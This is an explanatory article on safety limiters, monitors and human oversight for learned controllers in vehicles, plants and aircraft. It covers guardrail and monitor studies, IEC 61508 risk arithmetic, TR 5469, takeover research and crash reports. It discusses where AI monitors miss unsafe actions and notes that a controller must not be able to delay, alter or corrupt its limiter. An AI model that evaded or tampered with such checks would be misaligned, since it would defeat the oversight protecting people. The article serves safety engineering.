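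Larger aircraft have flown with a limiter and with a learned controller, but separately. The F-16 in the 2024 tests had a limiter, but a human flew it. Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in mock dogfights against a crewed fighter in 2023. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could switch the controller off. These flights show that a learned controller can handle a fast aircraft within agreed limits, but not how many accidents the safeguards prevented, because nobody repeated the dogfights without them.

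The best-known example from a working facility is Google's data-centre cooling. In 2018, Google announced that a learned system was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres, after two years of only making recommendations to the operators. Every five minutes the system chose new settings, and the local control system checked them against its own constraints before applying them. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. Later trials at two commercial sites outside Google saved about 9% and 13%.

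Energy savings measure how much less energy a plant uses with the learned controller than with the one it replaced. They do not show how often the local checks rejected a setting, or what would have happened if the setting had been applied. The savings are therefore evidence that operators can run a plant profitably under such checks, but much weaker evidence of how well the checks work. Cooling also leaves time to correct mistakes, because a building warms slowly and the conventional controls can still take over.

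### A guardrail that steers instead of refusing

Developers of language models often use guardrails, separate programs that block outputs they classify as harmful. Blocking doesn't help if the model is steering a car that can't stop. Pandya, Bland and colleagues built a guardrail called ReGuard that substitutes a safer action instead (*From Refusal to Recovery*, proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI).

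The simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s. At each step, a language model reads a text description of the car's position and the obstacles, and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. ReGuard, also a small language model, learned by trial and error in the simulator to predict whether an action still leaves a way to avoid every future collision, and which action is safest. In effect, it combines a learned estimate of the safe set with a learned fallback controller.

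The researchers first let the fallback drive by itself. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that received the car's exact position from the simulator did only somewhat better, reaching the goal safely in 85.2% of runs and failing in 13.2%. GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting and without special training, reached the goal in 39.5% of runs.

As a limiter for three language models of different sizes, ReGuard increased the share of safe arrivals for all of them without retraining. A guardrail that could only stop the run had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the simulation before a crash counted as avoiding it. The car didn't reach its goal any more often, and a real car at 10 m/s would have kept moving.

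Adding a separate recovery controller to that guardrail barely helped either. The guardrail had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash in the next step, and by then it is usually too late to steer away. This is the same mistake as testing only the vehicle's current state at 34 metres. ReGuard avoids it because its monitor and fallback learned together.

ReGuard's monitor recognised only 56% of the actions that led to a state from which its fallback could not recover. This would alarm a designer of physical limiters, because the monitor often erred on the unsafe side and, unlike a barrier function calculated from braking distance, has no proof that limits its errors.

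In another experiment, the guardrail could only give advice to a simulated driver, which was also a language model. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and the guardrail intervened in 62.1% of steps. When the researchers told the simulated driver to listen only to advice that seemed urgent, arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. No people took part, so these results are weak evidence of how a human driver would respond.

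Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that reliably identifies which actions cause harm. Such a simulator is easy to build for a car among fixed obstacles, but for traffic it would have to include how other people drive.

### A monitor for silent failures

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tried to catch the perception errors that a limiter can't detect. Their framework, FAME, detects when a network gives a wrong output with high confidence and the system reports no error. Engineers write a rule about the network's output in a formal language, and software turns the rule into a small monitor that runs alongside the network.

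In the experiment, a network searched camera images from a driving simulator for pedestrians. The rule required the network to detect pedestrians within 30 metres of the car, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of images. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the network.

The trial used 100 ordinary scenes and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In the difficult scenes, the network failed silently 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one of the failures it caught, low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the network's output for 12 images in a row. The monitor raised the alarm because a person who had been close to the car could not have vanished. In the two failures it missed, the network had classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue,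 and no rule covered that.

There were no false alarms in the ordinary scenes, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of scenes, which would be far too high if the car braked hard at every false alarm. The detection rate is also uncertain because there were only 31 failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%.

A more basic problem is that the researchers recorded a failure when the network's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks. The high detection rate therefore results partly from how they defined failure. It shows that the monitor works as its designers intended, but not that it would catch 93.5% of dangerous errors.

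The experiment also ended at the alarm, so it doesn't show whether a fallback controller would have prevented a collision. If the vehicle travelling at 20 m/s braked at an alarm about a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, it would still hit the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The lower speed could save a life, but the rule would need to cover a greater distance for this vehicle to avoid the collision.

### When the simulator agrees with the limiter

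The perfect safety records in this field come mostly from simulations in which the limiter's assumptions hold. Krasowski and colleagues subjected their drone to random disturbances, but only within the range the limiter allowed for. The mathematics therefore rules out violations, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software has no serious bug. It can still show how well a controller learns under each method, which was its purpose. The researchers argue that a simple model with a large enough allowance for disturbances can also cover a complicated machine, provided engineers check the model against recordings of how the machine really behaves.

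Limiters work less well when conditions differ from the model, as they did for the small arm with the moving hazard and the four-legged robot on the slippery ramp. Both did much better with a suitable limiter than without one, but both still had failures, so designers can't count on the zero failures seen in simulation.

Comparisons between methods also need some suspicion. Hamilton and colleagues reran published experiments on safe reinforcement learning with the original code and found that the comparisons were often set up in the safe method's favour. For instance, its controllers might start from easier positions, or have settings tuned to the task while the ordinary controllers kept the defaults. After the researchers corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They also criticised papers that report a single training run, because the random starting point of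 training alone can decide whether a controller succeeds.

A limiter can reduce safety if it is trained on the wrong data. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) tested a learned filter on the transport of deformable objects. Without a filter, 57.8% of runs were safe. A filter that kept adapting to the current controller and surroundings raised this to 80.2%, but a fixed filter trained only on earlier data lowered it to 18.2%.

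## How can a limiter be shown to be safe enough?

The 240 collision-free runs in the robot-arm trials could not rule out a collision rate of about 1%. Accidents in plants and vehicle fleets must be far rarer than that, so engineers combine estimates of how often the limiter has to act and how often it fails, and argue that its failures are unrelated to the need for it to act. They usually follow IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly.

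### How much risk the limiter has to remove

Under IEC 61508, engineers first list a machine's hazards and estimate how often and how severely each would cause harm without protection. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, the preferred remedy is a design that removes the hazard, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. A limiter is a protective device. A warehouse vehicle with a motor too weak to exceed walking pace would depend on a limiter much less.

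Someone also has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles that car makers use, for example that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces, or that its benefits should outweigh any risks it adds. Suppose the answer for a chemical plant is one serious accident in 1,000 years. The plant's learned controller gives a dangerous command 0.5 times a year, and each would cause an accident if it reached the actuators:

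required risk reduction = 0.5 / 0.001 = 500

The limiter may therefore fail on at most one demand in 500, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. If it fails on one in 1,000, the expected number of accidents per year is

0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005

This is one accident in 2,000 years, half the tolerable rate.

IEC 61508 grades such functions by safety integrity level (SIL), with separate scales for functions that rarely have to act and for those that act often or all the time:

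| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

One failure in 1,000 demands is at the better end of SIL 2. Reaching a level depends on how the limiter is developed as well as on how reliable its electronics are. A mistake in the limiter's model is a systematic failure, which recurs under the same conditions until someone changes the design. No wear-out statistics exist for such mistakes, so the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter with each level. The IET describes the level as the confidence that the function will work, and notes that it rests partly on engineering judgement about which methods to use.

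### When retraining changes the sum

Suppose the plant retrains its controller, which then issues 50 dangerous commands a year. The earlier multiplication no longer applies, because IEC 61508 reserves that formula for functions that have to act no more than once a year. Using it anyway would give 0.05 accidents a year, or one every 20 years.

The reason lies in where the figure of one in 1,000 comes from. Suppose the limiter's hardware can fail silently and stay failed until technicians test it, which they do once a year. On average, a failure then goes unnoticed for half a year, so

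probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

A probability of 0.001 corresponds to 0.002 limiter failures a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With 50 demands a year, a dangerous command arrives about a week after the limiter fails, so nearly every failure causes an accident before the next test. Each failure causes only one accident, because the accident reveals the fault and the plant stops for repairs. The accident rate is therefore close to the limiter's failure rate of 0.002 a year, or one accident every 500 years.

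This is four times the old rate and twice the tolerable one, although the limiter hasn't changed. Testing the limiter more often, every six months, would have halved the risk with the old controller but makes almost no difference with the new one. The plant needs either a more reliable limiter or one that checks itself much more often than dangerous commands arrive and shuts the plant down when it finds a fault.

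Multiplying the number of demands by the probability of failure still works if failures come from the situation and not from broken hardware. A working limiter may pass one dangerous command in 1,000 because its model is wrong under rare conditions. Repairs won't change that rate, so 50 demands a year will lead to an accident every 20 years on average. The earlier estimate for the heated tank, whose trip failed once in 100 demands, assumed failures of this kind. A designer who quotes a probability of failure has to know which kind of failure it describes.

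Both calculations assume that the limiter's failures are independent of the dangerous commands. If 2% of the original controller's dangerous commands result from a frozen sensor that also causes the limiter to fail, these alone would cause 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 accidents a year, twenty times the first estimate. Making the limiter's electronics ten times more reliable would barely change the total, because most of the accidents would come from the shared sensor.

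### What job is the AI doing?

TR 5469 adds a classification of the AI itself. Its usage levels describe how closely the AI is involved in a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | A network decides when to apply the emergency brake |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network diagnoses wear in the emergency brake |
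| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, for a function that can decide automatically | A network helps to write the limiter's code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A network helps to write the brake's diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A driving network affects how often the limiter has to act |
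| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network chooses music on an isolated computer |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can make up for what they lack. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

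The existing concepts of risk reduction are enough for every class of technology at level D, but Class III technology has no recognised route to approval at levels A to C. Level D is also the only level at which the report allows the AI to keep learning during operation.

Without a limiter, the vehicle's network alone decides whether to brake for an obstacle, which is a safety function at level A1. An adequate, independent limiter takes over that function. The network then drops to level C because it can still change the demand rate, meaning how often the limiter has to act, and TR 5469 gives such a change as its example of an indirect effect. This helps the developers of a Class II network, who can concentrate on keeping the number of demands low. Under the classification, a Class III network gains nothing until it reaches level D.

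One way to argue for level D is to assume that the chemical plant's controller gives a dangerous command in every cycle. Accidents then happen no more often than the limiter fails, so a limiter with at most 0.001 dangerous failures a year (about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour) meets the target with any controller, including a retrained one. An assessor would still want proof that every command passes through the limiter, that the limiter can recover from the worst command in every permitted state, and that the network cannot delay the limiter, alter it or corrupt its measurements. Shared causes of failure, such as the frozen sensor, need their own analysis.

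Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a similar argument. A developer can claim that the machine tolerates any output of the AI, that other components prevent the resulting hazards, or that the AI averts greater risks than it creates. The first claim requires bounds that do not depend on AI, such as a software cap or a mechanical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far. Adelard expects this claim to work only for simple outputs or physically confined machines.

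The consultancy also warns against declaring an AI independent too quickly. A network that only analyses a plant's logs cannot trip the reactor, but an operator may act on what it reports. Similarly, severe injuries were still possible with the hands-off steering feature despite its QM label, so a low classification needs evidence.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 does not fit controllers. TR 5469 describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, for instance to make a prediction, and gives the algorithm no safety role of its own. Ladkin contrasts this with NASA's adaptive flight controllers, in which a neural network helped determine the commands to an aircraft's control surfaces. Such a controller is one of the main influences on safety, so any safety function has to act between it and the actuators.

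Ladkin's description of where a limiter belongs is clearly right. The objection is weaker against the rest of TR 5469, because the report's clause on supervision already includes a conventional function that bounds an intelligent controller's output. Prediction is also only one example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges.

### Which commands are unsafe, and when

These calculations cover only the hazards that someone has listed. Traditional methods for finding hazards focus on component failures, so they can miss accidents in which every part works as designed. For example, a limiter might brake correctly for a cardboard box and cause a rear-end crash.

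System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from control instead. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to systems that contain AI. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, including the people in it, and ask of each command how it could be unsafe. For the vehicle's brake command at 20 m/s, the answers include:

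| How the command is unsafe | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The vehicle coasts from 36 metres | It hits the obstacle at 20 m/s |
| Given when it should not be | Full braking on a clear road | A lorry close behind hits the vehicle |
| Too early | Full braking from 150 metres | The vehicle stands in a live lane, 117 metres short |
| Too late | Full braking from 30 metres | It hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s |
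| Ended too soon | Full braking from 36 metres stops after 3 seconds | It rolls into the obstacle at 2 m/s |
| Applied too long | The brakes stay on after the obstacle has gone | The vehicle is stuck on a railway crossing |

A single threshold on braking force would catch none of the timing errors. Each row becomes a requirement, such as keeping the brakes on until the vehicle has stopped.

The analysts then look for causes in the controller's algorithm, its model of the machine, the sensors, the actuators and the delays between them. Braking may come too late because the limiter's model assumes a dry road, or because a distance reading is out of date. The limiter needs the same analysis as the network, since its interventions are commands too. For example, the Airbus protection system commanded the nose down when it should not have, because probes had frozen.

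STPA produces scenarios and requirements but no probabilities, so it can supplement the SIL calculation but not replace it. Barrett and colleagues limit their work to a simple control structure during operation and demonstrate the method on an AI system that monitors chats, so their work does not show that the method finds every unsafe command in a physical machine.

The IET recommends looking for deviations with guidewords such as "too much", "too little", "too early", "too late" and "opposite". "Too little" adds a case to the table above: braking that starts on time but is too weak. The IET also suggests including a data scientist, who may recognise failures of a learned component that process engineers would not think of.

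### Tests that make the limiter fail

In their specification on controllability, ISO/IEC separate functional from non-functional testing and note that tests of control must account for the transfer of control. For the vehicle, a functional test could check whether a command to accelerate near the obstacle leads to braking, and whether the network stays locked out until the release condition holds. A non-functional test could measure how long the limiter takes to intervene when the computer is busy. The specification also provides for retrospective validation, which for a fleet could mean comparing recorded interventions with those the designers expected.

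The limiter rarely has to act in ordinary driving, so testers use fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. They can hold the network's output at +3 m/s², freeze the distance reading, delay a message or cut the power to the limiter's computer. Before injecting each fault, they write down what the vehicle should do. They should also break the limiter itself to find out whether its self-check detects the fault.

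Fault injection makes it feasible to test a limiter's probability of failure on demand. To show with 95% confidence that a limiter fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent demands without a failure. At one demand every two years, this would take 6,000 years of operation, but a test rig that creates one demand a minute would take 50 hours.

The result holds only for situations like those on the rig. If all 3,000 tests use a dry road, they don't measure how the limiter performs on ice. The Bureau of Indian Standards report suggests including rare but serious events more often than they occur in reality, in proportion to their risk. The testers then have to weight the results, or the measured failure rate will not apply to real traffic.

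A failure rate per hour is much harder to test. To support 0.002 failures a year at the same confidence, the limiter would have to run for about 1,500 years without a dangerous failure. Engineers usually calculate this rate from records of how often the individual parts fail, which works for relays and memory chips but not for mistakes in the model.

### After the AI changes

Hobbs and colleagues see an advantage in not having to verify a limiter again when the network changes. Adelard, by contrast, recommends extensive retesting and possibly a new hazard analysis after an update. These positions are compatible because the proof that the limiter blocks a dangerous command still holds after an update, even though the estimate of how many such commands it will receive no longer applies. An update may also change a data format or use more computing time, which could affect the limiter if it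 is not fully separate from the network.

The IET recommends an impact analysis and automated tests that check each new version against the original pass criteria. For a learned controller behind a limiter, the tests should also count the limiter's interventions. The plant's safety calculation assumed 0.5 dangerous commands a year. At that rate, the chance of two or more in the first month after retraining would be less than one in 1,000. At 50 a year, it would be 92%. The operator can therefore use an intervention log to detect a changed demand rate within weeks and go back to the old version.

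This check works only if the controller stays the same for long enough to count. Adelard thinks a controller that keeps learning in service can be justified only if the machine can tolerate any future behaviour of the controller. This is close to TR 5469's condition for level D.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Adelard and the IET both want conventional engineering around the AI, and the IET doubts that anyone could trust AI enough to let it replace conventional safety systems. Adelard accepts that some behaviour may be too complex for a conventional monitor and that another AI might have to supervise it. But it warns that a network's own confidence value is not a probability and must not be used in a reliability calculation.

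A working limiter is also not enough for approval in the nuclear sector. British operators have to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, so they must compare the AI with the alternatives. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same bounds would be just as safe. The operator therefore has to show that the AI does something useful that a conventional controller could not do as well, which is harder when the bounds are tight.

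For AI that plans long sequences of actions across several systems, Adelard expects monitors to react only once the machine has reached an unsafe state, because nobody can list all the safe sequences in advance. It would restrict such AI to uses that don't affect safety or to settings with external constraints on the machine, such as an enclosed space. A limiter on a single valve or brake is a much easier case.

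Neither document is binding. Adelard wrote its report under contract to the regulator and lists safety monitoring of autonomous AI as a topic for further research. The IET warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law. TR 5469 contains no requirements either, although Ladkin notes that courts may treat such reports as evidence of good practice.

A successor that sets requirements, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is in preparation. BSI says it is needed because existing functional safety standards leave gaps for AI. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 as a project. Its scope expressly includes safety functions without AI that protect a system with AI, so it should cover limiters. In 2024, the IET reported a planned publication date of 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.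 A committee draft still needs another vote before publication.

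## How do limiters relate to human oversight?

According to ISO/IEC, controllability is a technical prerequisite for human oversight because it makes a working interface between person and machine possible. For example, an operator whose brake button isn't connected can watch the machine but can't use the button to stop it.

Controllability does not guarantee human oversight. The external agent that controls a system may be a limiter, so a vehicle with a good limiter can be fully controllable with nobody watching. Oversight can also fail when an operator has working controls but is looking away, has only two seconds to act, or lacks the authority to interrupt a profitable process.

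### What the limiter leaves to people

A limiter enforces bounds that people have chosen. Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance for a braking deceleration of 4 or 6 m/s², but someone has to decide which figure to assume, how many accidents are tolerable, and whether the car should brake hard for an object that is probably a cardboard box. These choices involve weighing one person's risk against another person's time, so measurements cannot settle them.

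People also have to judge whether the controller is pursuing the right goal, because a limiter only checks that commands stay within set limits. A vehicle's limiter will allow every command on a safe drive to the wrong town, and a chemical plant can stay within its temperature and pressure limits while making a product that nobody can use.

People may also notice harms that the limiter's model leaves out, such as a parked robotaxi blocking an ambulance. Someone must be accountable for the result. After an accident, investigators can ask who set the threshold, who approved the last update and who read the intervention log.

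### Milliseconds, minutes and weeks

The vehicle's limiter has 100 milliseconds for each decision, which is too little time for any person to make it. Human judgement becomes useful when there are seconds or minutes to decide.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe such decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic management. After an accident or a technical failure, railway controllers may have to change a train's speed, route or platform within minutes. For a temporary obstruction they may have a few hours. Grid operators work with a "Last Time To Decide":

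last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

Suppose a power line will overheat in 12 minutes, and shifting generation to other power stations takes 8 minutes. The operator has 4 minutes to decide. If nobody acts, automatic protection, the limiter in this example, eventually disconnects the line. This protects the line but may cause the disruption the operator wanted to avoid.

The same calculation works for the vehicle. At 20 m/s and 200 metres from the obstacle, a driver who wants to stop gently at 2 m/s² has to start braking within 5 seconds. If taking over the controls takes 2.7 seconds, the vehicle must alert the driver within 2.3 seconds. The limiter would not start braking for 8.2 seconds, and would then brake at 6 m/s². A driver who is alerted in time can stop comfortably, or perhaps change lanes and avoid having to stop.

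Engineers can review a limiter's interventions over weeks and revise the limits. Mussi and colleagues describe a similar role in highly automated railway rescheduling, where supervisors review the system's performance and adjust parameters such as delay thresholds.

Suppose a fleet's limiters brake 40 times in one week at the same bridge because a metal plate reflects the radar, and recordings show an empty road each time. The engineers could correct the processing for such reflections or make the radar less sensitive everywhere. Either change would remove the 40 false alarms, but the second could also hide a stationary car. Revising a limit is a safety decision that needs its own tests, even when the complaint behind it is minor.

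### A transfer of control, step by step

Suppose the vehicle is approaching roadworks that its network was not trained for, and a driver on board is reading. A transfer of control then takes five steps:

1. A monitor detects the roadworks and asks the driver to take over. The network keeps driving, and the limiter keeps checking its commands.
2. The driver stops reading, looks at the road and works out what is happening.
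3. The driver takes over the steering and the pedals. ISO/IEC calls this engagement, in which an agent takes over a set of control points. It can include a confirmation.
4. The network releases the same control points, which is disengagement.
5. The driver steers around the roadworks or stops.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If the network stops sending commands first, nobody is controlling the vehicle, and if it stops too late, the vehicle receives commands from two sources.

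ISO/IEC also notes that a transfer gives the new agent the control points but does not require the agent to use them. A driver can therefore complete the first four steps, have both hands on the wheel, and still drive into the roadworks.

ISO/IEC defines the cost of control to include resources such as time, space and energy, as well as side effects. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 54 metres during a takeover that lasts 2.7 seconds. If it slows down while it waits, it also delays the traffic behind, which is a side effect.

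During a handover, the vehicle's software may register a knee against the wheel as the driver taking over, and the driver may believe the vehicle is still braking when it isn't. A designer can reduce the first risk by requiring two signs of engagement, such as hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and the second by displaying who is in control. If the software can't confirm in time that the driver has taken over, the fallback controller has to stop the vehicle.

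### How long people take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these transfers. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect from a small turn of the wheel or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. In one analysis of 520 cases from the literature, mean takeover times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

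The average takeover time is a poor basis for design because some drivers take much longer. Researchers have often given distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but some studies found that this left drivers poorly aware of their surroundings. Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, so a longer warning isn't always better.

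Liang and colleagues propose adding a buffer to each driver's predicted takeover time. In the studies they compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 173 metres in those 8.65 seconds. Sensors with a range of 52 metres cover less than a third of that distance, so a driver can't serve as the fallback for a vehicle with such sensors.

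Some cars on the road give the driver hardly any warning that they need to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025), drivers read a text for about six minutes while a simulated car drove itself at 110 km/h. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead, while two faster cars approached in the left lane. Of the 113 drivers analyzed, 50 crashed, mostly into the first of the faster cars.

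At that speed, a vehicle travels 244 metres in 8 seconds. A driver who braked at 6 m/s² after 2.7 seconds would have stopped more than 80 metres short of the obstacle. Many of the drivers who crashed therefore had a safe option but chose a dangerous lane change. Most of those who succeeded stopped or slowed down considerably before changing lanes.

The researchers deliberately chose a hard scenario, in which 59% of drivers had crashed in an earlier study, so the 44% collision rate does not apply to takeovers in general. The rate may be slightly too low for this scenario, because they excluded five participants for technical problems or improper manoeuvres, including failing to respond at all.

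They also tried to predict who would crash from driving experience and tests of memory, attention and coordination. The best model was right for about 71% of drivers, but it missed 20 of the 50 who crashed. An employer who selected supervisors this way would still hire many who fail.

### What happens on real roads

Simulators can exaggerate or understate danger, so recordings from ordinary driving are valuable. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with partial automation. These systems steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and the driver often takes over without being asked.

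The researchers examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or kept following another car. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver started doing so before the automation disengaged. In real transfers of control, therefore, the driver and the automation often both act on the car for a time.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the car ahead when control passed from the automation to the driver. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the transfer than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the transfer.

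This doesn't show that the drivers made matters worse, since they often take over because the gap is shrinking, and it keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. Nobody can tell from the recordings what the automation would have done. But the danger often peaks just after the person takes over, which is a good reason to keep a limiter active throughout the transfer.

Wang and Zhou also built a model of how drivers brake after a takeover and applied it to the seconds before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in faster than the model predicted. A limiter that waits until the last safe moment may therefore provoke takeovers even when it would have stopped the car in time. A smaller γ, which spreads the braking over a longer distance, could make the limiter easier for a person to supervise.

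### The case against relying on a supervisor

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes two crashes in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. In both, a Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free mode, drove into a stationary car at more than 115 km/h. Three people died in total. According to the recorded data, neither the drivers nor the cars' systems braked or steered before impact.

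The San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's infotainment screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone. The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation and that Ford's driver-monitoring system had serious gaps. A brief glance at the road reset the system's distraction timer, and the system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

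Better monitoring would help, but the supervisor would still have to watch a machine that almost always does well and respond correctly within seconds when it doesn't. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation also takes away the practice operators need for the moments when it fails. Mussi and colleagues likewise want systems that preserve human skills.

A control room supervisor may have too much to attend to. In the eleven minutes before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Engineers in the process industries usually assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm at least one time in ten. This is a design convention, not a measured error rate, but it shows how little they rely on the response. In the chemical plant with 0.5 dangerous commands a year, an operator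 who fails one time in ten would allow one accident every 20 years, compared with one every 2,000 years for the limiter.

A supervisor can also take the blame for a system they had little chance of controlling. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove, and relied on the operator alone to brake in an emergency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a role a "moral crumple zone", since the person absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

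### The case against relying on a limiter alone

The Ford crashes also show the weakness of the opposite approach. The cars had automatic emergency braking, but the NTSB concluded that the system probably could not handle a stationary car approached at motorway speed in the dark. In both cases, the car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the obstacle, which an attentive driver might have taken as a warning.

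People can also notice when the limiter itself is wrong. In 2014, frozen probes caused an Airbus A321's protection function to pitch the aircraft down. A new emergency procedure then had pilots disable that function by switching off two of the three units that supply air data. A more powerful limiter that pilots could not switch off would have made that flight more dangerous.

The Bureau of Indian Standards report says that a technical supervisor, such as a limiter, may not be feasible for highly complex decisions or for a system that has learned new behaviour. The report suggests instead a human supervisor who approves decisions or intervenes in critical situations, but warns that this may not reduce the risk enough and may even increase it.

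### Who may override the limiter?

The Bureau's example of such an added risk is a driver who doesn't notice black ice, sees no reason for the automated car to go so slowly, and takes control.

Suppose the vehicle's limiter has detected the ice and holds the speed at 15.7 m/s, so that the vehicle can stop within the 52-metre range of its sensors. The driver takes over and accelerates to 20 m/s. If an obstacle then appears at 52 metres, the vehicle hits it at about 12 m/s (43 km/h), even if the driver brakes immediately. If the limiter had still been checking the driver's commands, the vehicle would have stopped in time.

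A driver can therefore take over from the network without removing the limiter. The driver may steer and slow down freely but still cannot exceed the limiter's maximum speed. The vehicle should also display the reason for the limit, for example "Ice: stopping distance 82 metres". The Bureau suggests a more advanced aid, a simulation that shows a supervisor the likely outcomes of different decisions.

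A limiter may wrongly block a driver's correct command. If it has stopped the vehicle on a railway crossing because the sensors mistook a plastic bag for a wall, the driver has to be able to move the vehicle. The designer has to decide when the driver's command takes priority over the limiter.

One reasonable rule is to let people make the machine more cautious at any time, but to put conditions on anything that makes it less cautious. For example, the vehicle's driver could override the limiter by holding down a button, but only to move at up to 1 m/s. Even on the ice, the vehicle could stop from that speed within about 20 centimetres, and a collision would have only 1/400 of the energy of one at 20 m/s. On a railway crossing, however, 1 m/s may be too slow if a train is coming, so the permitted speed would have to depend on the location. Aircraft need a different rule, because an order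 to slow down or stop can be dangerous.

A temporary override differs from a setting that switches the limiter off for the whole journey. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers disable automatic emergency braking, and for letting them use partial automation without the system that helps them keep to the speed limit. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and a car needs about 2.6 times the distance to brake from the higher speed. The NTSB found that at 45 mph the collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

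The learned controller should never have the authority to override its limits. Engineers may change the limits permanently, but only through a revision process that includes tests and a record of who approved the change. If a control room uses temporary overrides every day, the engineers should find out whether the limit is badly set or the operators have stopped taking it seriously.

### What Article 14 requires

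Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers build some measures into the system and may leave others to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What a limiter can contribute | What is still missing |
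|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | A log of interventions and their causes | Someone who reads it and understands it |
| Stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much | Very little, and a reliable limiter may strengthen the tendency | Training and practice |
| Interpret the output correctly | A display of the commands it replaced and why | Knowledge of the wider situation |
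| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A protected route to the actuators | A control point for the person |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The fallback controller that brings it to a halt | A stop button and time to use it |

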